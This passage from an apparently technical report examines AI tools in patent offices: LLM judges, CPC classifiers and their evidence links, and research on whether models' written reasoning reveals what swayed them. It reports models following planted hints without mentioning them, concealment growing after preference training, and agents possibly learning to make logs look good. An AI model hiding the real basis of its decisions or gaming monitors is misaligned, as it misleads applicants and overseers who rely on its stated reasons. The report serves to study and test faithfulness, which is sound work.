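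The third point is especially welcome because it rewards statements grounded in what the agent opened. But an agent trained this way may also learn to open documents and vary its queries to make its logs look good. Its logs would then be weaker evidence that the documents influenced the decision. There's no sign yet that this has happened, and the better search results suggest that much of the improvement was real.

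### Models as judges

Experts can't easily grade thousands of office actions, so PatRe and PatEx-Gym use language models as judges. The judges compare each draft with the examiner's real office action and grade it from 1 to 10 on soundness, clarity, completeness, constructiveness (how useful its guidance is) and language style.

In PatRe, models scored much better on style than on substance. When given the examiner's references, GPT-5-mini scored 7.84 for style and 3.07 for soundness. The gap fits the support-leg example, but the instructions to the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, exaggerate it. If a draft has the wrong outcome, the judge must give it no more than 3 for soundness, however good the analysis. If half the outcomes are wrong, even otherwise perfect drafts can average only 6.5. The soundness score therefore partly reflects decision accuracy.

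The instructions sensibly require the judge to penalise a draft that reaches the right outcome for the wrong reason. But they make the examiner's office action "the absolute reference", so a valid rejection over a different document would count as a serious failure. The judge checks technical statements against summaries of the references, and must treat anything missing from a summary as nonexistent. If the summary of D1 mentioned only averaging, the judge would have to treat a correct statement about paragraph 15 as invented.

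PatRe's scores for applicants' replies can't be compared directly with its scores for office actions either. For replies, the judge's instructions define soundness as how specifically the reply answers the rejection. GPT-5-mini got 8.71 on this measure, but a reply can be very specific and still be wrong.

Three doctoral students in intellectual property graded 100 of the office actions and 100 of the replies. The judge's scores correlated moderately well with theirs (0.68). On Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, the judge reached 0.448, no better than the 0.449 reached by simply marking each decision right or wrong.

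The students also rated style lower than the judge did. They gave GPT-5-mini's office actions with references 5.65 for style and 4.50 for clarity, while the judge gave them 7.84 and 7.77. The soundness scores were closer, at 2.42 from the students and 3.07 from the judge. Overall, the students preferred DeepSeek-V3.2 to GPT-5-mini, while the judge ranked GPT-5-mini higher. That reversal could be chance, since there were only 100 office actions spread over seven models, but the judge does seem to score fluent text too highly.

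PatEx-Gym averages the scores of three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. This reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, though Claude Opus 4.7 is also one of the models being tested. The judges ranked the models very similarly, with an agreement of 0.849 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the scores, but the judges would also agree if they all favored fluent legal prose.

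PatEx-Gym's scoring gives a lot of weight to form. Submitting the right files in the right structure counts for one-sixth of the total, and each of the five graded qualities counts for another sixth. Format, clarity and style therefore make up half the score, so a model could improve its total quite a bit without getting any better at comparing claims with prior art.

Researchers could use planted errors to test the judges as well as the examiners who review drafts. They could change one fact in a sound rejection, such as what paragraph 18 of D1 describes, and leave the style and format alone. If the judges gave both versions similar scores, an office would know not to rely on them to check drafts. Neither PatRe nor PatEx-Gym reports such a test.

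## Automated classification and the evidence shown for a symbol

A patent office has to decide which technical field an application belongs to before an examiner searches for prior art or writes a refusal. Offices have automated this step further than most other steps. The EPO has also built a classifier that links a suggested classification symbol to passages in the application as evidence. Those passages may fit the symbol without having led the model to it, just as a written rationale may fit a decision without having led to it.

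### What a symbol decides

The EPO and the USPTO share the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), a scheme with about 250,000 symbols. For example, A23G includes making ice cream, and A23G 9/086 is for making it in batches in a rotating container.

The USPTO uses classification to match an application to a qualified examiner and to set how much time that examiner gets, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's audit *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023). Examiners also search by symbol. Suppose the mail-sorter application often mentions letters and envelopes, so a classifier puts it under B07C, which covers postal sorting. The file might go to an engineer who knows conveyor belts, and a search confined to that field would miss D2, the document about a newspaper archive. The wrong symbol also stays on the published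 application, so examiners looking for prior art on text classification may miss it years later.

Search tools that compare texts by meaning should limit this damage, because they can find D2 whatever symbol it has. But the USPTO's automated search pilot used the application's symbols as well as its text, so a wrong symbol could have distorted those searches too.

Classification errors are common. Between March 2021 and December 2022, the two contractors that classified new US applications had average error rates of 19% and 27%, although their contracts allowed only 10%. The office accepted the work to avoid delaying examination. It began routing applications by CPC symbol in October 2020 but paused the change in August 2022 after examiners complained of getting applications they weren't qualified to examine.

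An American examiner who thinks a symbol is wrong can challenge it, and a supervisor rules on the challenge. The auditors looked at 87,384 challenged items from groups of examiners chosen partly because they made many challenges. Examiners gave no explanation for 8,580 items, and supervisors denied 5,899 without giving one. In the 17 applications with more than four challenges, an average of 399 days passed between the end of the first challenge and the end of the last.

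Applicants have no role in this process as the audit describes it. Section 132 probably doesn't entitle them to reasons, because assigning a symbol does not reject a claim. In Europe, Rule 111(2) probably doesn't either, because a symbol is unlikely to count as an appealable decision. An applicant can write to the office to point out a mistake, but probably can't insist on an answer.

### When a short explanation is enough

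This is less unfair than it sounds, because a wrong symbol does not by itself lead to a refusal and the examiner can correct it. Anyone who knows the field can read the claim and the definition of B07C and see within a minute that they don't match. That check depends little on how the model arrived at B07C. Rai made a similar argument about how an examiner found a document.

For large batches, a measured error rate protects people better than reasons do, because someone can check a few hundred symbols but nobody would read a rationale for every document. Whenever the classification scheme changes, the EPO has to reclassify old documents, 100,000 to 200,000 of them a year according to Klenner-Bajaja's *AI applied to Classification Use Cases at the European Patent Office*. An examiner trains a model on some of the documents and checks a test batch. If the quality is good enough, the system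 reclassifies the best batch automatically.

The case for short explanations fails when nobody checks the symbol, which the EPO's autoclose procedure allows if the AI's suggestions match symbols from elsewhere. A match is reassuring only if the two sources make different mistakes. EIP's *Report on EPO Patent Knowledge Week* describes an application for a "locking assembly, drawer assembly, and a storage cabinet". The EPO's software relied on the keywords and chose the symbol for drawer locks. A human examiner saw that the invention was a latch system for a fridge drawer and put it in A47B, a furniture class. A hurried person at another office could easily have relied on the same keywords.

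Held (2025), in *CPC and Artificial Intelligence at the EPO*, explains that each new round of reclassification uses all the earlier work, including the AI's own, as training data. The next model may therefore learn any mistake that gets past the sample check. In March 2026, WIPO's *Report adopted by the Committee of Experts* (2026) stressed quality control, transparency and human oversight for AI-assisted reclassification. WIPO also confirmed that it would not use the results of its own AI tests for reclassification.

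### The EPO's classifier and its links to evidence

The EPO uses AI to route files and to suggest the full set of symbols for a document. Held reports that AI now routes all search files and sends 90% of them to the right directorate, while people handle complex cases and re-routing.

*The EPO's experience in machine learning /automation* (Alconchel Ungria, 2020) describes a simple safeguard in an older version of the routing system. Each of about 1,400 ranges of symbols had its own confidence threshold. If the model suggested a surgical symbol with a confidence of 0.67 and the threshold was 0.65, the file went straight to the examiners. If the confidence was 0.59, a person classified the file first. Quality was 91% for both the software and the human classifiers, though the software presumably handled the easier files.

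Suggesting every relevant symbol is much harder. Klenner-Bajaja's team trained a model on about seven million groups of related applications and tested it on another million. The team merged rare symbols into broader ones, which left 117,000 for the model to choose from. For about 80% of the test cases, the model's top five suggestions included at least one symbol that an examiner had assigned. On average, its top ten included about half of the examiners' symbols. Examiners see the suggestions in their own software and accept or delete each one.

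That human step seems necessary. In an earlier pilot covering 21 technical fields, the office added three machine-chosen symbols to documents that other offices had already classified. The classification became more complete but somewhat less correct.

*Supporting innovation in Europe* (Aledo Lopez, 2025) presents the explained version, "Auto-Cla AI explained", as a classification model "with links to evidence". The EPO does not appear to have published its method for computing the links or any test of them.

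The method matters because very different methods could produce the same screen. The software might measure how much each passage influenced the symbol. It might instead classify each passage separately and link to those that would get the same symbol on their own. The office's plan for the years up to 2023 included "classification at passage level". Or the software might take the finished symbol and search the application for text that resembles its definition. Links found this way would be post-rationalization, even if every linked passage fitted the symbol perfectly.

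WIPO's public tool, IPCCAT, predicts symbols in the International Patent Classification, which is coarser than the CPC. WIPO's *AI-based Classification for IP Data* explains that users get the most likely symbols with a confidence level and can browse background information about each one. That information explains what B07C covers, but doesn't show that the word "envelope" led the model to predict it. WIPO reported in 2019 that the right symbol was among the tool's top three predictions 84% of the time, but Intepat's *IPC Automatic Text Categorization* notes that the tool has run on a new model since October 2025.

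The USPTO's tool only labels which of an application's symbols relate to something claimed, and the office uses those labels to route applications and allot examination time. The tool was also meant to assign symbols, but the office halted that part because of performance and maintenance problems. Such (2021), in *Patents artificial intelligence tools*, compared the tool with a control on 250 applications a month. With the tool, agreement on symbols and labels together was 1.7% lower, but agreement on labels alone was 0.6% higher where the underlying symbols were correct. By March 2022 the office was using it for all new utility applications.

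The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) found that the USPTO had never defined success for the tool. An early business case required that "less than X%" of documents be challenged, but the X was never replaced with a number. Only 56% of the examiners who answered a survey knew that AI applied the labels, though most examiners did not answer. An examiner who doesn't know that a model chose a label has less reason to check it. The USPTO had also told applicants very little about the tool.

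### How highlighting works, and how to test it

Highlighting methods give each word or passage a score for how much it contributed to the symbol. The simplest way is to delete a passage and run the model again. If p(s | x) is the model's score for symbol s given the text x, the importance of passage i is

p(s | x) − p(s | x without i).

This takes one extra run per passage. A method that needs less computation calculates how quickly the score would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. Another works backwards through the network from the final score, dividing that score among the parts that produced it until every word has a share. These methods use different approximations, so they can highlight different words for the same decision.

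A deletion test checks whether a highlight is faithful. The tester removes the highlighted text and sees whether the symbol changes, then removes a random passage of the same length for comparison.

Suppose a classifier assigns the mail-sorter application to G06N, which covers artificial intelligence, when an examiner would choose G06F, which covers general data processing. The software highlights feature (b), computing a vector for each sentence with a neural network. The description also contains a paragraph that the applicant's attorney puts in every software application, listing neural networks, decision trees and a dozen other techniques. The numbers below are made up.

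| Text given to the model | Score for G06N | Score for G06F | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole application | 0.72 | 0.20 | G06N |
| Without the highlighted passage | 0.66 | 0.25 | G06N |
| Without a random passage of the same length | 0.69 | 0.22 | G06N |
| Without the attorney's standard paragraph | 0.24 | 0.65 | G06F |
| Highlighted passage only | 0.31 | 0.52 | G06F |

Deleting the highlighted passage lowers the score for G06N by 0.06, not much more than the 0.03 for a random passage. Deleting the standard paragraph lowers it by 0.48 and changes the symbol. The last row also shows that the highlighted passage alone would not have produced G06N. The attorney's standard paragraph determined the symbol, but an examiner who saw only the highlight would find it sensible, since feature (b) mentions a neural network. The same paragraph could be sending all of that attorney's applications to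 the wrong team.

Deletion tests can mislead too. If the words "neural network" appear in 12 places, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though the model relies on the phrase, so the tester has to delete all 12. Deletion can also leave broken text unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. The random passage partly controls for this. If an office computes its highlights by deleting single passages, deleting the top passage again adds no evidence, so the office would need to delete several passages at once or replace them with neutral text.

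None of this is difficult for an office that runs its own classifier. The EPO could take a thousand applications and publish how often removing the linked passages changes the symbol, and how often removing random passages does.

### Training a classifier on a model's reasons

A classifier can also present its evidence in words. *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to write a brief justification before each level of a symbol, first the section, then the class, then the subclass. As with any chain of thought, the symbol may not depend on the justification.

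Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, use such reasons differently. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Here the teacher, Qwen3-30B, reads a patent, predicts its CPC subclasses and writes a rationale of under 60 words. The researchers don't treat the rationale as true. They use it to estimate how far the student should trust that training example, by averaging three indicators:

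- Self-consistency: the teacher writes three rationales for the same patent, and software measures how similar they are.
- Class entailment alignment: software measures how similar the rationale is to a definition of the predicted subclass, which a language model also wrote.
- LLM agreement: a second model, Qwen3-32B, grades from 1 to 5 how well the rationale supports the predicted label, and a formula converts the grade to a number between 0 and 1.

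The student's error on each patent counts in proportion to this average, and the researchers can discard patents below a cutoff. The data were about two million US patents filed between 2006 and 2015, with 637 possible subclasses and 49,900 patents for testing.

The table gives the results for the smallest student, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Micro-F1 pools all the predictions, so common subclasses dominate it. Macro-F1 averages over subclasses, so a rare one counts as much as a common one.

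| Training examples | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | All subclasses exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without trust scores | 0.821 | 0.401 | 64.8% |
| Trust above 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.400 | 64.6% |
| Trust above 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 | 79.3% |
| Trust above 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 | 93.0% |

Down-weighting doubtful examples seems to have achieved almost nothing by itself. With a trust-score cutoff of 0.5, which removed very few patents, the results were the same as without trust scores. The gain came from removing every patent that scored below 0.9. The formula for the second model's grade may be one reason so few patents scored below 0.5. If the grade goes in unscaled, even the worst possible grade, 1, becomes 0.73.

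The headline 38.7% improvement in Macro-F1 compares a student model of three billion parameters (0.556) with a baseline of 0.6 billion (0.401). Between models of equal size, Macro-F1 rose from 0.401 to 0.404. For Micro-F1, a simpler method that used every rationale without filtering already reached 0.942, so the filter added 0.018. It is also surprising that discarding training data could raise the share of exactly right answers from 65% to 93%. If the cutoff had also removed hard patents from the test, that alone would have raised the scores.

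None of the three indicators measures faithfulness. A teacher that bases its decision on the attorney's standard paragraph could still cite feature (b) three times in a row and score high on self-consistency. The other two indicators measure whether the rationale fits the label, and a rationale written to justify a finished decision will fit very well. Fit with the definition matters most for accuracy. Without that indicator, the share of exactly right answers fell from 93% to 69.5%, and with it alone the share was 92.2%. Even if the other two scores are perfect, an average above 0.9 requires a similarity to the definition above 0.7.

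The filter may therefore reject faithful rationales. The rationale "G06N, because a standard paragraph lists neural networks" would be true of the teacher in the example, but the second model would probably give it a low score because it does not resemble any definition of G06N. The false rationale about feature (b) would pass. Rejecting the true rationale may well improve accuracy, since a patent that the teacher labelled because of boilerplate is a poor training example. But a high trust score is then no evidence that the teacher gave its real reasons.

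Yoo and colleagues also had three people with patent examination experience rate the rationales for 1,000 patents. The trust scores correlated fairly well with the ratings (0.685), and the researchers suggest attaching the scores to classification decisions so that reviewers know which to check first. That could be sensible, but the raters judged logical consistency, fit with the subclass and plausibility, and nobody changed a patent's text to see whether its label changed. The rationales also come from the teacher model, while the student model would do the classifying, so an examiner shown a rationale next to the student's symbol would be reading another model's reasons.

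## Planted hints: do models admit what swayed them?

An examiner can judge whether a rationale fits a classification symbol, but can't see whether the model chose the symbol for that reason. In a hint test, researchers supply one of the reasons by planting a cue in the prompt. They check that the cue changed the model's answer, and then whether the model's text mentions it. Models often leave the cue out, though how often depends on the model, the cue and, to a problematic degree, how the researchers count.

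### How the test works

Most studies use multiple-choice exam questions and follow roughly the same steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, for example A.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, for example a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to C.
4. Read what the model wrote in the second run and record whether it admits relying on the cue.

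The result is

admission rate = (answers that changed to the cued option and whose text admits the cue) / (all answers that changed to the cued option).

If the cue changes 100 answers out of 500 and the text gives the cue as a reason in 25 of those 100, the rate is 25%. The other 400 answers don't count, because a cue that didn't affect an answer isn't one of the reasons for it.

Step 3 is less reliable than it looks, because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases where a model got a problem wrong, then gave the right answer after a hint and never mentioned the hint. When asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of these problems. The hints in that study pointed to the right answer, which a model may well find on another attempt. Hints that point to a wrong answer are better evidence,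 because a model is much less likely to pick that particular wrong answer by chance.

### The early results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-hint design in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they planted cues, such as patterns in the position of the right answers, and found that the cues influenced models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks but did not appear in the models' explanations.

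In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, gives average admission rates of 25% for Claude and 39% for R1. The rates were 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU, a broad set of easier exam questions. Training the models further to get answers right raised the rates only slightly.

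### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from the same two exam sets. Each question appeared once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The cues produced 10,276 changed answers that could be judged from the text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning included a statement that it had relied on the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

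Young also used another method, which searched the text for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows the admission rates from both methods.

| Cue | What the prompt contains | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
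| Metadata | A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth cue, which moved the target option into first place, changed too few answers to give a useful rate.)

The gap for the professor cue is very large because it is unclear what counts as an admission. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), gives the example of a model that mentions the professor's suggestion, then writes, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The phrase search counts this as an admission, but Claude does not, because the text presents the professor as agreeing with a conclusion that the model reached by itself.

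Claude's reading seems better here, since the model had given a different answer before the professor was mentioned. The equivalent in a patent case would be a draft that compares D1 with the claim and adds that another office reached the same view. The applicant could see the cue but would get the wrong impression of how it affected the draft's conclusion.

DeepSeek-R1's admission rate was 74.8% with Young's main method, against 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judges applied different criteria. Whatever the explanation, admission rates from different studies can't safely be compared. The ranking of models and cues within a study is probably more informative.

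### What reaches the user

Reasoning models produce their reasoning and then an answer for the user. An office action corresponds to the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) analyzes 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which a model changed its answer, using software to search the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords linked to the cue.

| Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the answer | Share of changed answers |
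|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the cue about two-thirds of the time. The models differed a lot, with Qwen3.5-27B leaving the cue out of the answer after mentioning it in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases and Step-3.5-Flash doing so in 94.7%. GPT-OSS-120B used a keyword in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers.

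The keyword search probably overstates how often models admit a hint's influence in their reasoning. The keywords include "consistent", "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning, and a reasoning text can be thousands of words long. For the consistency cue, the search found a keyword in roughly 83% of cases, while Claude found an admission in only 35.5%. False matches can't explain the zero for GPT-OSS, though a brief answer to an exam question leaves less room for a mention than an office action would.

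If the pattern carries over to patents, an office that kept only the letter and deleted the reasoning would lose the text more likely to mention the cue. That is a fairly good argument for keeping both, although even the reasoning contained none of the keywords in about one case in eight.

### Asking the model directly

An examiner might ask whether anything else in the file had influenced the draft. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned a planted hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4%. Telling them beforehand that someone was monitoring their reasoning barely changed the unprompted rate (21.8%).

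These figures are shares of all trials, including those where the hint had no effect, so they are not admission rates in the sense used above. A model that noticed a wrong suggestion and ignored it has not hidden the basis of its answer. The applicant would want to know whether the model relied on the hint, not just whether it noticed it.

Instructing models to look for hints and report them raised the figure to 100%. It also cut accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, and the models followed the wrong hints more often. On questions with no hint, Mehta counted a reported hint 68.2% of the time. But the software that detected reports searched for words including "hint" and "metadata", so it may have counted "I see no hints here" as a report of a hint. If so, the 100% figure may also be inflated.

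### Results on newer models

Newer models still follow planted hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 science questions it could usually answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer in data surrounding the question. They measured how often the model gave the planted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer without the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

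A model that often follows hints does not necessarily conceal them often. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was in the middle of the group for concealment, while GPT-5.5 followed fewer and concealed the largest share. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of their newer models' reasoning, so in some cases of apparent concealment, the model could have mentioned the hint in reasoning that the summary left out.

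OpenAI doesn't have that problem with its own models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which a patient's opinion accompanies a health question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the reasoning gives what looks like an independent rationale, so a second model reading it has trouble detecting the influence. Astra's final answers, however, cite the opinion more than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the reverse of the pattern Young found, so an office can't assume the reasoning will always be more candid than the final answer. Astra also writes shorter reasoning than Sol, and more often writes almost none.

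Training seems to affect both how often a model follows hints and how open it is about doing so. Dhoot and colleagues compared published versions of the open model OLMo-3 from successive stages of training. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. In one case it calculated C, found B in the metadata, and wrote that it would go with B, "but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, it followed fewer hints but concealed a larger share of them, often by reworking its argument until it reached the planted answer. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, it followed fewer hints still, and the share it concealed did not clearly change.

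That is only one family of models. But the version that wrote "I'm not sure why" would produce terrible but unusually honest office actions, and a developer who trained it to write better drafts might remove that honesty without noticing.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the usual reading of these results, arguing that an explanation that omits the hint is not necessarily unfaithful. A written explanation has to compress a computation spread over billions of numbers, so it will always leave something out. It may be incomplete and still accurately describe the part of the process it covers. They don't claim that every explanation that omits the hint is faithful.

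Zaman and Srivastava tested this mainly on three small models, using the professor cue, a metadata cue and black squares that marked an option. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the texts were unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the texts that had failed.

One test replaced the model's entire written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. It did in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Another test modified the model so that it partly "unlearned" a single step of its reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed when it answered without writing out any reasoning. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the reasoning texts that could be tested contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

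They also sampled many texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If c of n sampled texts mention it, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For the professor cue, Google's Gemma model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the other two cues, taking more samples hardly helped the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise as a sign that the texts were incomplete, since a truly unfaithful model would not mention the hint however often one asked.

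This is the least convincing part of their case. The chance of at least one mention rises with the number of texts sampled, k, for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentioned it at random in 13% of its texts would reach 0.9 at k = 16. A model that mentioned it in 0.5% would reach only 0.08, and its curve would look nearly flat. So the different curves could reflect only different base rates. An applicant also receives just one letter, so the chance of a mention somewhere in 16 texts overstates the chance that the applicant would see one.

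Their last experiment is better. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, let c and c_h be the texts the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. The two effects are

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

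To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question and add, after the question, a text that was written under the hint's influence but doesn't mention it. For the professor cue, adding this text measurably changed the probability of the hinted answer on every model and question set in the main experiment. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata cue, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

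So the text often affects the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that such texts are often not purely after-the-fact justifications, and that models may leave a hint out because mentioning it doesn't help them reach an answer. But an indirect effect doesn't show that the text is honest, because a clever but bogus argument for C would also make C more likely when the model read it back.

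Young partly accepts the objection and cites the paper as a reason to think judges may miss indirect acknowledgments. The rest of the disagreement is largely about definitions. Jia and colleagues count completeness as one of three requirements for a faithful chain of thought, so one that omits a decisive hint fails their standard even if the answer depends on every word of it.

The two routes have different consequences for an applicant. Suppose a model misreads paragraph 18 of D1 because of a note in the file that another office rejected the claim, and then rejects the claim because of the misreading. The draft is incomplete because it omits the note, but an applicant who corrects the misreading has addressed a real cause of the rejection. If the note led directly to the rejection, correcting the misreading would leave the actual cause in place. An American court might accept the omission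 in the first case, because the census decision allows unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one.

Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. But the findings held when they repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

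A model's written reasoning could also be unfaithful because the model settled on its answer first and kept writing, as Boppana and colleagues found on general-knowledge questions. They stopped the reasoning once they could confidently predict the answer from the model's activations. This shortened the text by up to 80% on those questions and 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy.

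Some of the apparent deliberation was real. Passages where a model backtracked or wrote that it had suddenly realised something occurred almost only in responses where its internal prediction also shifted a lot.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern across several families of models. A model typically makes passing guesses and then settles on a stable, confident answer, often in a single step. Later steps don't change the answer's probability, and the researchers could shorten the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. If a novelty decision works like this, only the paragraph references the model wrote before it settled could have affected its answer, and an examiner can't tell from the finished text which ones those are.

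Agents that search for prior art also decide what to do next, for example whether to open a document. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's activations whether it would use a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the decision the other way, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the task. The model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it.

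The written reasoning can even contradict the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question on which the small model Llama 3.1 8B internally assigned a probability of at least 0.89 to the right option, 1.58 m/s, throughout 15 written steps. The calculation in those steps gave 0.5 m/s, and the model then wrote that its solution matched none of the options.

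However, not every early prediction reflects a settled decision. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that information can be readable inside a model even when the model isn't ready to act on it. In its arithmetic experiments, researchers could read the carried digits from inside the model with similar accuracy after different kinds of training. But when they interrupted the model's reasoning and made it answer, its answers were usually not reliably correct until near the end. A prediction from activations therefore needs support from other tests, such as forcing an early answer or altering the activations.

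### When the written reasoning is necessary

Many hint tests use questions from MMLU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark that models can often answer without written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that written reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and logic and makes little difference on knowledge-heavy questions. A model that can answer without written reasoning doesn't have to write down what decided its answer.

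In 2025 Emmons and colleagues argued that this changes once a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. Their experiments used only Google's Gemini models, so Dhoot and colleagues repeated them more widely. The hint gave a rule for computing the wrong answer instead of stating it. With A = 0, B = 1 and so on, "(X + D) mod 4" means adding 23 and 3, dividing by 4 and taking the remainder, which is 2, or option C.

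With these hints, most models silently gave the planted answer about as rarely as with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation. GPT-5.5's rate of silently following hints fell from 38 percentage points above the baseline to 5. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points above the baseline, though it received a different kind of puzzle. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop came from models failing to decode the hints and how much from models becoming less willing to follow them once they had to write everything out.

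They also measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at decoding the hint with written reasoning minus its accuracy when it had to answer at once. Necessity varied by model as well as by task. Most models needed to write out multiplications of large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. Even if one model needs written reasoning for a task, its successor may not.

Models also often wrote out the decoding when they could have done it silently. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it was at most 30% for every combination of model and puzzle type. This is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that a habit of writing out the decoding is less dependable than a need to do so, and that the habit could disappear if developers trained models against a system that monitors their reasoning.

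These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where admission rates were lower on harder questions. The difference probably arises because Anthropic made the question harder but left the hint just as easy to follow, so a struggling model could rely on the hint, while Dhoot and colleagues made the hint itself hard to use.

Copying a verdict from a note in the file is much easier than comparing a claim with a long document. The model's need to reason in writing therefore offers some protection when it actually makes the comparison, but very little when the file contains an answer it can copy.

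### Cues in a patent file

Real patent files contain many such answers. The table pairs some of them with the nearest cue in Young's experiment. The pairings are Claude's rough judgments, and the rates are not predictions for patent work.

| Cue in the file | Nearest planted hint | Admission rate for that hint |
|---|---|---|
| A draft verdict from the examiner | A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier office action | The model's previous answer | 35.5% |
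| Another office's rejection | An answer in the metadata | 69.9% |
| The order of the search results | The position of an option | Too few cases |
| The applicant's identity | None | – |

None of the hint experiments described here used patent files, and the patent datasets score models against examiners without adding or removing cues of this kind. PatRe comes closest, though not by design, because its later rounds include the earlier correspondence. In the support-leg example, the model rejected claims 1 to 10 again in the same words after the applicant had cancelled them. The first rejection may have swayed the model, but nobody reran the case without it.

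Some of these cues are legitimate. An examiner may look at what another office found, and a tool that writes up an examiner's decision is supposed to follow it. The problem arises if an office treats the model's agreement as a second opinion when the model has only repeated the examiner's view. If the model follows another office's rejection without saying so, the applicant also loses the chance to reply that the other office examined a differently worded claim. The applicant's identity should have no bearing on novelty. The USPTO left names out of the data for its automated search pilot, and an office could do the same for drafting.

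An office could run the test quite cheaply. For the three-feature mail sorter, it would give a model the claim and D1, record the verdict, and run the model again with an added line saying that another office had found the claim not new over D1. It would check the reasoning and the draft letter separately for any mention of that line. Some of the planted rejections should be wrong, because a model that changes its verdict to match a correct one may just have read D1 properly the second time.

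Tests on patent verdicts must also account for random changes. On a four-option question, a model that changes its answer at random will often pick an option the hint didn't point to. A novelty decision has only two outcomes, so every change from "novel" matches the cue, whether or not the cue caused it. Suppose a model finds 1,000 claims novel. When the office adds the cue, 160 verdicts change, and 40 of those drafts cite its influence, so the admission rate seems to be 25%. If 100 verdicts also change when the office reruns the claims without the cue, the cue caused only about 60 of the 160 changes, and the true rate could be as high as 67%. The office would have to run every claim several times both with and without the cue before it could trust either rate.

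## Testing whether a rationale predicts what the model does

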